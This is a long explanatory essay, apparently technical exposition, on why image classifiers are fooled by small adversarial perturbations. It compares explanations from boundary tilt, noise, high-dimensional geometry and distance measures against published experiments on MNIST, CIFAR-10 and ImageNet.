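Haldar and colleagues also tested the effect of extra dimensions on real digits by adding a plain grey border to MNIST images. A border three pixels wide increases the number of dimensions from 784 to 1,156 without changing the distances between images or adding information about the digits. Wider borders nevertheless reduced the L2 change needed to fool convolutional networks, though the effect eventually levelled off. By contrast, Tanay and Griffin found that enlarging the digits didn't make a linear classifier more vulnerable.

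The border experiment doesn't fit either theory exactly. The grey pixels have a value of 0.5, not 0, so training can change their weights, and their values don't differ between clusters. In a fully connected network, they would act like extra copies of the constant term in each unit. Training can use these pixels to adjust the score, and a search can then change their values.

### Does the boundary cling to the data?

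*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) suggests that training draws the boundary towards the data. The data manifold can be pictured as a flat sheet, with the initial boundary well above it. Images of one class are already on the correct side and have little effect, but images of the other class are on the wrong side, so training pushes the boundary down towards them. Where the boundary starts below the sheet, it moves up for the same reason. By the end of this first phase, it is close to the whole sheet. In a second, slower phase, it develops shallow dimples, so that it passes just below the images of one class and just above those of the other.

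In this account, a score that changes steeply perpendicular to the sheet makes training easier. In the formula g(x) + By, the dimples are |g(x)|/B deep, so a larger B allows shallower dimples and a gentler boundary. An adversarial example is then an image moved straight up or down through the nearest dimple. This would also explain why the changes look like noise rather than like the other class, which lies sideways along the sheet.

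Shamir and colleagues observed both phases when they trained small networks on points on a line in a plane and on a sheet in a cube. The sheet was at a height of 0.5, so here too training could change the weights for the perpendicular direction. For a large network on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. This is consistent with clinging, but the distance was already small at the start, and it doesn't show the boundary's orientation.

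To study the direction, they approximated the data manifold with autoencoders and measured how much of each adversarial change lay along it. They also searched for flips using only on-manifold directions. The ratios in this table compare the length of the whole change with the length of its on-manifold part:

| Dataset | Manifold dimensions | Ratio for a random direction | Ratio for adversarial changes | On-manifold distance ÷ unrestricted distance |
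|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 7 | 3.68 | 3.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 4.89 | 5.59 | 6.23 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 6.48 | 5.5 | 5.70 |

On-manifold flips were about four to six times further away than unrestricted ones. Searches that used only off-manifold directions needed changes just 1 to 3 per cent longer than unrestricted searches. These results don't strongly support the model, because nearly all directions in such a large space are off-manifold, so a boundary that faced a random direction would give similar results. On MNIST and ImageNet, the adversarial changes were less off-manifold than random ones. They were more off-manifold than random ones only for the CIFAR-10 network, and only slightly.

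If the boundary were flat, the last two columns would be equal, because restricting the search to the manifold would multiply the distance by exactly the ratio in the fourth column. They are nearly equal, so the results fit a boundary that is almost flat near each image and tilted by roughly 74 to 80 degrees from the manifold directions. The results are good evidence of tilt, but weak evidence that training creates it by pulling the boundary parallel to the data, because weights left over from a random start could produce much the same results.

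Tilt seems to explain only part of the closeness. The average on-manifold distance for ImageNet was 0.849, or about half a grey level per pixel value. Even when changes stayed on the manifold, these networks changed their labels after a change that nobody would notice, so errors within the manifold need an explanation too.

This conclusion depends on how well the autoencoders represent the manifold. Shamir and colleagues say the autoencoders may overestimate its dimension, and 3,584 is far above the 26 to 43 that Pope and colleagues estimated for ImageNet. If the manifold had 40 dimensions, a random direction would have a ratio of about 61. Many of the changes counted here as on-manifold would then be off it, and tilt could explain more.

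### Adversarial training

If tilt makes networks vulnerable, training that makes them robust should reduce it. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, conjectured that adversarial training does this. They trained a two-layer network to separate two elongated clouds of points in a plane. After ordinary training, the boundary tilted along the thin direction of the data and the adversarial points left the clouds. Adversarial training removed the tilt, more completely when the attacks used in training were stronger. The adversarial points then moved towards the other class.

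For MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of clothing images, Kim and colleagues used a generative network to project each adversarial image onto an approximate data manifold and measured how far the projection moved it. The adversarial images for adversarially trained networks were closer to the manifold than those for ordinary networks, and stronger attacks in training brought them closer still. This fits the conjecture, but the experiment did not measure the angle of the boundary. Kim and colleagues leave more thorough tests to later work.

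Shamir and colleagues think instead that adversarial training deepens the dimples and leaves the boundary's overall shape alone. The shortest route to the boundary would then run partly along the manifold, as Kim and colleagues found, but a slightly longer step straight off the manifold would still cause an error. If training had removed the tilt, that step would have to be much longer. Measuring how far the boundary lies from the data in that direction, before and after adversarial training, could therefore help to separate the two explanations.

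## Why does a search find errors that random noise misses?

Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to their training digits that was larger than the changes their search found, yet it caused no errors, even though the boundary runs very close to nearly every image. Random noise is spread over every direction in the input space, while the search concentrates the whole change in one direction.

Suppose the boundary near an image is flat and lies at a distance d. Add independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each of the n pixel values. The noise has a length close to σ√n, because n squared changes, each averaging σ², add up. But only the part of it perpendicular to the boundary brings the image any closer, and that part has a standard deviation of σ however many pixels there are. The noise causes an error when that part exceeds d. If μ is the share of noisy copies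 that the classifier mislabels, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, then μ = Φ(−d/σ), or

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a length of about 38.8. If this noise causes errors 1 per cent of the time, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the boundary is only 0.23 away. The search can therefore reach an error with a change 167 times shorter than the noise. The same calculation for other numbers of values gives:

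| Values per image | Length of the noise | Distance to the boundary | Noise length ÷ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.7 |
| 784 (MNIST) | 2.8 | 0.23 | 12 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 5.5 | 0.23 | 24 |
| 150,528 | 38.8 | 0.23 | 167 |

The distance to the boundary is the same in every row. In this calculation, extra dimensions make the noise longer but no more likely to cause an error.

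Reducing the error rate in noise doesn't move the boundary much farther away either. If the same noise caused one error in a million, the boundary would be 0.48 away, and at one in a billion it would be 0.60 away. Making errors in noise ten million times rarer would increase the distance by a factor of only 2.6.

### Do real networks follow the formula?

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested this link on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network mislabelled 1 per cent of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the loss. For most images, the distance to that error was close to what the formula predicts for a flat boundary. An adversarially trained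 CIFAR-10 network deviated the most, and its errors were further away than predicted.

They conclude that the errors are no closer than the networks' performance in noise would suggest, so explaining them doesn't require a boundary with strange properties. Individual images can still differ a lot from the prediction. With noise of 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1 per cent of the noisy copies of a panda "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the boundary with that label is 0.246 away, and a search for that label reached it at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found "indri" only 0.024 away. If that boundary were flat too, the network would label 38 per cent of the noisy copies "indri". So either the network mislabels noisy copies of this picture very often, or the boundary with "indri" isn't flat.

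A curved boundary can remove any link between the error rate in noise and the distance to the nearest error. Imagine a classifier that is right about every image within 38.8 units of the original and wrong about every image further away. It mislabels about half of the noisy copies, yet its nearest error is 38.8 units away. Ford and colleagues found a real exception in an adversarially trained MNIST network, which resisted small changes better than an ordinary network but did no better in noise. They attribute this to a boundary that isn't close to flat.

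Errors in noise do guarantee errors close to the noisy copies. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a noisy copy lands in a set of errors with probability μ, below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of that set, whatever its shape. A flat boundary keeps the errors as far away as this limit allows. In the sphere example, a typical noisy copy is close to the surface where the errors begin, even though the original is far from it. Ford and colleagues used 1,000 noisy copies of each test image to estimate the median distance to the nearest error, and found that all five networks they examined were close to the limit. These networks could therefore keep errors much further from noisy images only by making fewer errors in noise.

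The errors in noise still need explaining. People make fewer of them than classifiers do, and training a classifier on noisy images doesn't remove them. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of 0.15 until it labelled 99.9 per cent of the noisy training images correctly, but it labelled only 77.5 per cent of noisy test images correctly. An ordinary network labelled 95 per cent of clean test images correctly.

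### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier proposed that linearity in a high-dimensional space is enough to cause adversarial examples. Take a linear classifier with the score w·x, and change each pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. If the average size of a weight is m, the score changes by

w·η = εmn

where η is the list of changes. The L-infinity size of the change stays at ε however many pixels there are, while its effect on the score grows in proportion to n. Many changes too small to notice can therefore add up to a large one. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to "accidental steganography", in which the classifier responds to a faint hidden signal and overlooks much stronger ones. They also argue that a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes below 1/255 per pixel, because ordinary image files discard differences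 that small.

If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel. For weights of similar size, the score typically changes by only εm√n. With 784 pixels and ε = 0.25, the chosen signs change the score by 196m, while random signs change it by about 7m.

A linear classifier that separated the 3s from the 7s in MNIST with an error rate of 1.6 per cent had an error rate of 99 per cent after such a change of 0.25. The cancellation also explains why random noise was a poor substitute for adversarial training. The kind of deep network that such changes had fooled 89.4 per cent of the time still mislabelled 86.2 per cent of the altered images after training on images with a random +0.25 or −0.25 added to each pixel. After adversarial training, the figure was 17.9 per cent. (The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks of Ford and colleagues did benefit moderately from training on noise, which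 was as strong as 0.4 per pixel value.)

Tanay and Griffin object that w·x is also a sum over n pixels. If the weights and pixels keep the same distributions as the image grows, the score grows in proportion to n as well, so the change does not grow relative to the score.

To test whether extra dimensions make a classifier easier to fool, researchers enlarged images of the digits 3 and 7 from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, using linear interpolation. They added slight noise to both sets so that the images varied more. A linear support vector machine had an error rate of 2.7 per cent at both sizes. Making it mislabel 99 per cent of the test digits took an L2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The root-mean-square change per pixel was 0.164 for the small images and 0.155 for the large ones, so the changes were about equally visible even though the large images had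 51 times as many dimensions.

This is a good reply to the claim that dimension alone is enough, but it depends on what the extra pixels contain. Interpolated pixels repeat the evidence about the digit, so the score grows along with the change, but uninformative pixels, such as the grey border Haldar and colleagues added, don't add to that evidence.

Enlarging the digits also made noise much worse at finding errors, while the search did about as well as before relative to the size of the image. The boundary was 6.7 times as far away in L2, but the part of the noise that points towards it still had a standard deviation of σ. Each pixel of the larger images could therefore have 6.7 times as much noise before the classifier reached the same error rate.

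### Errors on a high-dimensional sphere

Other proposed explanations for why the errors are so close rely on geometry. They use concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional shapes, nearly every point is close to any set that takes up a fair share of the volume.

A sphere is the standard example. If we pick a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each of its coordinates is approximately normal with a standard deviation of 1/√n. For n = 500, that is 0.045, so most points are within a few hundredths of the equator, whichever direction we treat as north. A polar cap covering 1 per cent of the surface extends down to a height of 0.104 above the equator, so it is only about 0.1 from a typical point.

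Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used this to limit how far away a classifier's errors can be. Their artificial data lie on two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, and the label is the sphere a point belongs to. Of all sets of errors with a given share μ of the inner sphere, a cap has the largest average distance from a random point. For any classifier, the average L2 distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

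Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

This is the flat-boundary formula with σ = 1/√n. The theorem assumes that the data cover the sphere evenly. Its only assumption about the classifier is that it makes some errors on the sphere.

"Adversarial Spheres" reports that a network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. A search restricted to the sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. If the error rate were one in ten million, the average distance to the nearest error could be at most about 0.23. Across 60 networks of three kinds, trained on different amounts of data, the average distance was always close to the maximum for the measured error rate.

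A search can find errors very close to the data without leaving the data manifold, which here is a sphere. These errors are as likely as any other points on the sphere, and the data vary equally in every direction along it.

A simpler network, whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, learned to separate the same 500-dimensional spheres perfectly when it had unlimited data, so high dimension didn't make the errors inevitable. With a million training points, its estimated error rate was no more than about 10⁻¹¹, yet the ellipsoid was too long or too short along more than half of its 500 axes. On a random point, the mistakes along different axes nearly always cancel out, but a search can find the rare points where they don't. Ordinary training doesn't reliably prevent these errors. When training started from a perfect solution, it lowered the network's average loss but brought errors back within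 1,000 steps.

Gilmer and colleagues also checked whether a similar limit could explain the errors on MNIST. They made a hypothetical set of errors by cutting off the 1 per cent of digits furthest out in the direction in which the digits vary most. The average distance from a digit to this set was 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent had errors only 1.3 away on average. For an adversarially trained network with an error rate of 1.4 per cent, the estimated distance was 5.0, though the true distance may be somewhat shorter. So an error rate of about 1 per cent doesn't force errors to be as close to the digits as they are in ordinary networks.

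### Limits that apply to every classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a limit that doesn't require the classifier to make any errors. It applies to images with n pixel values between 0 and 1, which fill an n-dimensional cube. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, and let U be the highest density that the class's images reach anywhere, where evenly spread images have a density of 1. For a random image from that class, the probability that the classifier mislabels it or that an L2 change of at most ε gives it another label is at least

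1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

(The 2018 text has 2π in the exponent. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* corrects this.)

In the proof, the classifier assigns at least half of the cube to other classes. By concentration of measure, all but exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube's volume lies within ε of that part. Only images in the remaining volume are safe from a change of size ε, and the probability that an image from the class falls there is at most U times that volume.

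If the images are spread evenly, U is 1, and at least 99.3 per cent of them are within 1 unit of another label. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is a change of about two-thirds of a grey level per value. But images spread evenly over the cube look like static. The limit becomes useless if each pixel value in a class stays within half of its possible range. The class then fills at most 1/2ⁿ of the cube, so U is at least 2ⁿ, and the formula gives no information until ε exceeds about 0.47√n. For the same image size, that is a length of 182, or a change of nearly half the full brightness range in every pixel value.

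Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't imply that the new label is wrong, because it also covers perfect classifiers, whose label changes on clear images would all be correct. It therefore can't explain why the smallest change that flips a photograph's label nearly always produces an error.

Shafahi and colleagues themselves argue that the distribution of the data, rather than its dimension, is the main cause of vulnerability. As part of their evidence, they enlarged MNIST digits by copying each pixel into a block. Later work has extended the geometric approach to particular kinds of network. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), for example, applies it to convolutional networks with random weights.

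### Are photographs spread out enough?

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* measured whether real images meet the theorems' assumptions. Pal, Sulam and Vidal had proved in 2023 that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its images in a volume that shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. If the classes are also far enough apart, one does exist.

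The 2026 paper fitted a box around the images of each class, aligned with the directions in which they vary, and wrote its volume as e^(−λn), so e^(−λ) is the side of a cube with the same volume. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, so the side fell from 0.45 to 0.05. Photographs of food and AI-generated pictures gave similar results. With these values, the limit from Shafahi and colleagues is informative only if the mean squared change per pixel value is above λ/π, or about 0.25 for the smallest seed images. The mean squared changes that fooled the networks were typically between 0.000001 and 0.0001.

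The boxes probably underestimate the volumes because each seed class had only 300 original photographs, and the researchers made about 100 altered copies of each photograph to get enough images for the calculation. But correcting this is unlikely to make the theorem's limit apply to a mean squared change of 0.0001, because λ would have to fall from 0.80 to about 0.0003.

The paper then tested 192 networks on the same images at different resolutions. The shrinking changes mentioned earlier were mean squared changes per pixel value, which are different from L2 distances. This table converts some of the results for ResNet-50 into both measures. They are the changes needed to fool the network on 90 per cent of the images it had labelled correctly:

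| Images and training | Grey levels per value, 64 pixels a side | Grey levels per value, 400 pixels a side | L2 distance, 64 pixels a side | L2 distance, 400 pixels a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| Food, adversarial training | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated pictures, ordinary training | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

For the larger food images, the L2 distance to an error was larger, but the changes needed were less visible. The L2 distances grew only 2.2 and 2.6 times, whereas they would have grown 6.25 times if the change per value had stayed the same, as it nearly did for the linear classifier on enlarged digits. For the AI-generated pictures, where the task was to identify the program that made each one, even the L2 distance shrank.

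Higher resolution also reduced the extra change needed to reach a wrong label chosen in advance, relative to the change needed to reach any wrong label. For the most robust network on the food images, reaching a chosen label took 3.6 times the mean squared change of reaching any wrong label at 64 pixels a side, and 2.6 times at 400. The paper proves that the extra change eventually becomes negligible as the dimension grows, but the proof relies on the same kind of spread-out data that the photographs don't provide.

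So errors became easier to reach in larger images even though the theorems no longer applied. The paper doesn't establish whether the cause is geometry, the images or the networks. The simplest geometric explanation, that larger images give the network more inputs, can't explain the result for one classifier. It uses CLIP, which receives every image resized to 224 by 224 pixels. Without any defence, the mean squared change needed on the food images still fell more than sixfold between 64 and 400 pixels a side. The larger images may contain more fine detail for CLIP to respond to.

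### People label the same images

Human judgements are the clearest evidence that high dimension doesn't force labels to change so close to photographs. People's labels also divide the cube into regions, and images of cats fill far less than half of it. The theorem from Shafahi and colleagues requires nothing else of a classifier, so it applies to human labels too. If photographs of cats were spread out as evenly as the theorem assumes, nearly every one would be less than a grey level per value from an image that people wouldn't call a cat. But people can't see a change that small, so their labels don't change. Photographs therefore can't be spread out that evenly, and this conclusion doesn't depend on the fitted boxes.

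In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) likewise judges that high-dimensional geometry alone probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples. Zhao also describes learning problems in which a robust classifier exists and the data are sufficient to identify it, but no algorithm in a broad family can find it efficiently. People can label photographs robustly, but ordinary training on pixels may not find a way to do so.

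Random noise is a poor guide to the nearest error because a flat boundary at a fixed distance becomes harder to hit by chance as pixels are added. The distance itself depends on the classifier. For MNIST digits, which all have 784 pixels, adversarial training increased the average distance to the nearest error from about 1.3 units to about 5.

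## Does measuring distance in pixels push the search away from realistic images?

Under an Lp distance, brightening two neighbouring pixels is as large a change as brightening one and darkening the other, although neighbouring pixels in real images usually brighten together. Freiesleben argues that ignoring such dependencies leads the search towards images with less support in the training data.

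### Two neighbouring pixels

If two neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.98, and each is scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, then the data have a variance of 1.98 along the direction (1, 1), in which both pixels brighten equally. Along (1, −1), in which one brightens as the other darkens, the variance is 0.02. The standard deviation of real images is therefore about ten times as large along (1, 1) as along (1, −1).

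Now suppose a linear classifier has the weights w = (1, −0.8). We start at the average image, where both values are 0, and the label flips once the score has risen by 0.5. The shortest change under L2 is

r = 0.5w / ‖w‖² = (0.305, −0.244)

This change is only 0.39 long, but it moves the two pixels in opposite directions. The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual that is. It is √(rᵀΣ⁻¹r), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the pixels, and it expresses a change in standard deviations of the data. The change that minimises it is

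r = 0.5Σw / (wᵀΣw) = (1.5, 1.25)

This table compares it with the smallest changes under the pixel distances:

| Distance minimised | Change to the two pixels | L2 length | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | (0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 2.51 |
| L2 | (0.305, −0.244) | 0.39 | 2.74 |
| L-infinity | (0.278, −0.278) | 0.39 | 2.78 |
| Mahalanobis | (1.5, 1.25) | 1.95 | 1.86 |

The change that accounts for the correlation is five times as long as the L2 change but produces a more ordinary image. If the pixels follow a normal distribution, about 18 per cent of real pairs are at least that unusual, compared with 2.3 per cent for the L2 result. The gap widens quickly as the correlation rises. At a correlation of 0.998, the L2 change is the same, but its result is 8.7 standard deviations from the mean, and only about one real pair in 2 × 10^16 would be as unusual. The change that accounts for the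 correlation would produce a result 2.4 standard deviations from the mean.

Changing only one pixel hardly helps keep an image realistic. Freiesleben thinks sparse changes often preserve the dependencies in tables of loan data, but if two variables are strongly correlated, changing one without the other still breaks the dependency.

The result also depends on the classifier's weights. If the weights were (1, 1), L2 and the Mahalanobis distance would both give the change (0.25, 0.25), which is ordinary. The L2 search produces an unrealistic change in the example because the weights point within about 6 degrees of (1, −1), a low-variance direction. This is the tilt that Tanay and Griffin described. A pixel distance leads the search off the manifold when the boundary is tilted, because it doesn't count a change as larger when it is in a direction in which real images hardly vary.

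### Do real searches find improbable images?

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, tested whether adversarial images have a low probability under the training distribution. Nobody knows that distribution exactly, so they estimated it with a PixelCNN. This is a generative network that goes through an image row by row and predicts each value from the ones before it. Multiplying the probabilities of all the values gives the likelihood of the whole image:

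p(x) = Π p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1))

Researchers usually convert p(x) into bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image. A lower number means a more likely image.

They trained the PixelCNN on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Then they altered test images to fool a separate classifier, a ResNet with 92 per cent accuracy, using several searches that included DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's method. No pixel value could change by more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. The PixelCNN assigned systematically lower likelihoods to the altered images than to the originals, although it was trained without any information about the classifier or the searches.

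Song and colleagues measured how unusual an image was by counting how many of the N training images had a likelihood no higher than its own. If the count was T, the image's p-value was (T + 1)/(N + 1). The p-values of unaltered test images were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for images from the training distribution, but those of the altered images clearly were not.

A PixelCNN assigns an image a lower likelihood when its pixel values are harder to predict from earlier ones. The drop in likelihood for adversarial images is therefore fairly direct evidence that adversarial changes disturb the usual relations between pixels.

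Random noise had the same effect on the likelihoods without causing nearly as many errors. This table gives the ResNet's accuracy after different changes, all with the same limit of 8:

| Change to the test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| Random noise | 87% |
| One step along the slope of the loss | 15% |
| DeepFool | 6% |
| Carlini and Wagner's search | 0% |

The p-values separated the noisy images from the unaltered ones more easily than they separated the images produced by DeepFool or Carlini and Wagner's search, which make smaller changes. The classifier was usually right about the noisy images, even though they were easier to recognise as improbable, and usually wrong about the images from the other two methods. A low likelihood therefore can't be enough to cause an error.

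Song and colleagues nevertheless attribute the errors mainly to covariate shift, where the classifier receives inputs from a different distribution than the one it learned from. They suggest that a bias shared by many neural networks protects them from random noise. That is plausible, but it means that errors also depend on the kind of improbable image, which the likelihood doesn't measure.

The size of the drop can also be misleading. Song and colleagues report that adversarial images typically have likelihoods several orders of magnitude lower than ordinary ones. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a thousandfold drop in likelihood adds only about 0.003 bits per dimension.

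### High likelihoods for the wrong images

Likelihoods can also be a very poor guide to whether an image comes from a different source than the training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained several kinds of generative model on CIFAR-10, which shows animals and vehicles, and then tested them on the photographed house numbers of SVHN. The models assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Glow, whose likelihoods can be calculated exactly, averaged 2.389 bits per dimension on the house numbers and 3.464 on the CIFAR-10 test images, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Over the 3,072 values in an image, that difference amounts to a factor of about 10^994 in favour of the house numbers. A PixelCNN, the type of model that Song and colleagues used, also assigned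 them higher likelihoods.

Their explanation depends on how spread out the images are. Near the average image, the log-likelihood usually curves downwards, so images that stay closer to the average get higher values. If two collections have the same average image x₀, the difference between their average log-likelihoods is approximately

½ Tr[ ∇² log p(x₀) (Σ_q − Σ_p) ]

where Σ_p is the covariance of the training images, Σ_q is that of the other collection, and ∇² log p(x₀) is the curvature. When the curvature is negative, a collection with less variance gets a higher average. The house numbers have roughly the same average as CIFAR-10 but vary less. Summed over the pixels, their variances in the three colour channels were 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, compared with 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues worked this out fully only for a simplified version of Glow, but the explanation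 also fits other results. For example, moving all the colours towards grey raised the likelihood of both collections, and images of a single constant colour scored best of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

Even a perfect estimate of the density would have this problem, because a point can have a very high density and still look nothing like the data. In a normal distribution over 3,072 independent values, each with a standard deviation of 1, the density is highest at the exact average, where it is about 10^667 times higher than at a typical draw. Yet practically every draw is about 55 units from the average, because there is so much more space further out.

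This matters less for the comparison by Song and colleagues than it may seem. An adversarial image has the same content as its original and almost the same colours and contrast, so the differences that favoured house numbers largely cancel out, leaving mostly the added speckle. Their result is therefore good evidence that the search disturbs fine texture, but it doesn't show whether the altered image is less realistic in any way that would matter to a person.

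### Measurements with diffusion models

More recent work uses diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. These models estimate the score, which is the slope of the log-density at an image. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection* measured how steep this slope is, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness* compared whole collections of images.

*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) found that cleaner images typically had shorter slopes and more strongly perturbed images had longer ones. It interprets this as a sign that adversarial images are far from the regions of high density. The same pattern appears in the two-pixel example, where the distribution is normal and the slope is −Σ⁻¹r. The slope's length is 19.4 for the L2 change and 8.9 for the change that respects the correlation.

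But a steep slope isn't the same as a low density, and the slope measured for a given image depends on the noise level at which the model evaluates it. Random noise also has components in low-variance directions, so it should steepen the slope too. The measurement therefore supports the finding that strong perturbations disturb the image, but it doesn't explain why only some of them cause errors.

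If low density caused the errors, moving adversarial images back towards the distribution of clean images should correct them. Diffusion models can do something like this by adding noise to an image and then removing it, which is called purification. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* measured the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two collections of images using features that a network computes. Purification brought the collection of adversarial images closer to the clean ones. But across purification methods and settings, a smaller distance didn't consistently go with better robustness. Distances meant to reflect the meaning of the images didn't explain the improvement in robustness either.

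This is further evidence that we can't predict an error just from how far an image is from the training distribution. It doesn't rule out density as part of the cause, because purification also changes the images in other ways, and the Fréchet distance describes a collection of images rather than a single one.

### Searching along the manifold

We can avoid estimating densities by building a dataset whose manifold is known. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built one called FONTS by taking the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating them. Every image comes from a known letter and font and six numbers that describe the transformation. Changing those numbers moves an image along the manifold, while most other changes to its pixels move it off the manifold.

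They searched in pixel space, allowing each value to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 and stopping as soon as the label flipped. Then they looked for the point on the manifold closest to each altered image, keeping the letter and font fixed. The closest point was almost always the original image, so the search had moved nearly at right angles to the manifold. They got the same result for EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits, where they approximated the manifold around each image using its 50 nearest neighbours.

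As with the measurements by Shamir and colleagues, the right angle alone is weak evidence that the search is biased towards leaving the manifold. A random change to a FONTS image would also have about 99.6 per cent of its length off the manifold, or about 97 per cent for EMNIST with 50 neighbours.

In their next, more informative experiment, they changed the numbers that generate the image rather than its pixels, by up to 0.3 each, and looked for a setting that would flip the label. For the real collections, they trained a separate generative network on each class and searched over its inputs. These searches also found errors, though they were harder to find. On FONTS, the classifier mislabelled letters after their angle or shape changed. On EMNIST, one change removed the tail of a handwritten 8, and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, one removed the collar of a pullover.

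Both these on-manifold changes and the noise-like, off-manifold ones cause errors, but the on-manifold changes are usually larger in Lp distance, so a search for the smallest pixel change rarely returns them. This is the clearest evidence that measuring distance in pixels affects which errors the search finds.

### Errors that more data can fix

The two kinds of error also respond differently to training data. Stutz and colleagues trained five networks at each training set size, from 250 to 40,000 images. As the training set grew, test error fell and the on-manifold search succeeded less often. The relationship was clear on FONTS and EMNIST but weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the generated images were less like the network's errors on real test images. Training on the errors that the on-manifold search found also improved ordinary accuracy, particularly on FONTS with few training images.

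Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold errors are ordinary generalisation errors. These errors occur where real images are possible but the training set has none nearby, and more data fills those gaps.

In contrast, the success rate of the pixel search barely changed as test error fell, except for adversarially trained networks. Measuring the average size of the change needed on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, led to the same conclusion. This second measurement is a useful check because a limit of 0.3 might be so generous that the search succeeds almost every time, which would hide any improvement in the success rate.

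Freiesleben's word "unseen" combines two ideas. He thinks the dangerous inputs are realistic images missing from the training data, which describes the on-manifold errors well. But pixel searches mostly find errors in regions that stay empty however many ordinary images we collect, because real images don't vary in those directions. Wachter and colleagues suggest that perturbed images lie just outside the space of real images, which seems closer to the truth for these errors.

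The distinction is less clear for real photographs. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that their generative networks only approximate the manifold, and most of the on-manifold images for CelebA were not very realistic. Even on FONTS, the letter used to generate an image isn't always the one a person would read. For example, an H turned on its side can look like a capital I with serifs.

### Would a better distance return fewer errors?

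Freiesleben considers this an open empirical question. He suggests testing it by measuring distance between higher-level features, such as those a convolutional network computes just before its final classifying layers. This would come closer to comparing objects than comparing pixels does, but he doubts it would solve the problem. One reason is that a single feature often responds to several different things, so two images can have similar features without people seeing them as similar.

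Taking the features from the classifier itself creates a more basic problem. A distance based only on those features is zero between any two images with the same features, however different they look. If a realistic 7 and a speckled 3 produced the same features, they would be equally close to the original 3, and minimizing the distance would not favor the 7.

His other reason for doubt applies to any distance that matches human perception. Many adversarial images look almost identical to the originals, so they should also be close under a good perceptual distance, and the search would still return them. Freiesleben notes that researchers have already found adversarial examples using distances inspired by perception, including the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much brightness has to move and how far, and a Perceptual Adversarial Similarity Score. Others have changed the physical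 conditions that produce an image instead of editing its pixels.

Using a perceptual distance instead of a pixel distance probably won't remove the errors. If a classifier mislabels an image that people can't distinguish from the original, that image will be perceptually closer to the original than almost any real member of another class. The search will then still return an error, though it may be a different one.

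The argument doesn't apply to distances that measure how unusual a change is. Faint speckle is hard to see, but it can be a large change relative to how real images vary, as the two-pixel example shows. Freiesleben uses both ideas of distance. He objects to pixel distances because changes that are small in pixels can break dependencies between real-world variables, but his doubt about better distances relies on how similar the images look.

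In the two-pixel example, suppose people judge the label by total brightness and change it once the two values have risen by a combined 2.5. The L2 change raises the total by only 0.06, so the classifier's new label is wrong. The Mahalanobis change raises it by 2.75, so the new label is correct. But if people changed the label only after a rise of 3, the Mahalanobis search would return an error too. Accounting for the correlation leads the search to a more ordinary image, but whether the new label is correct there depends on how well the classifier's boundary matches human judgement.

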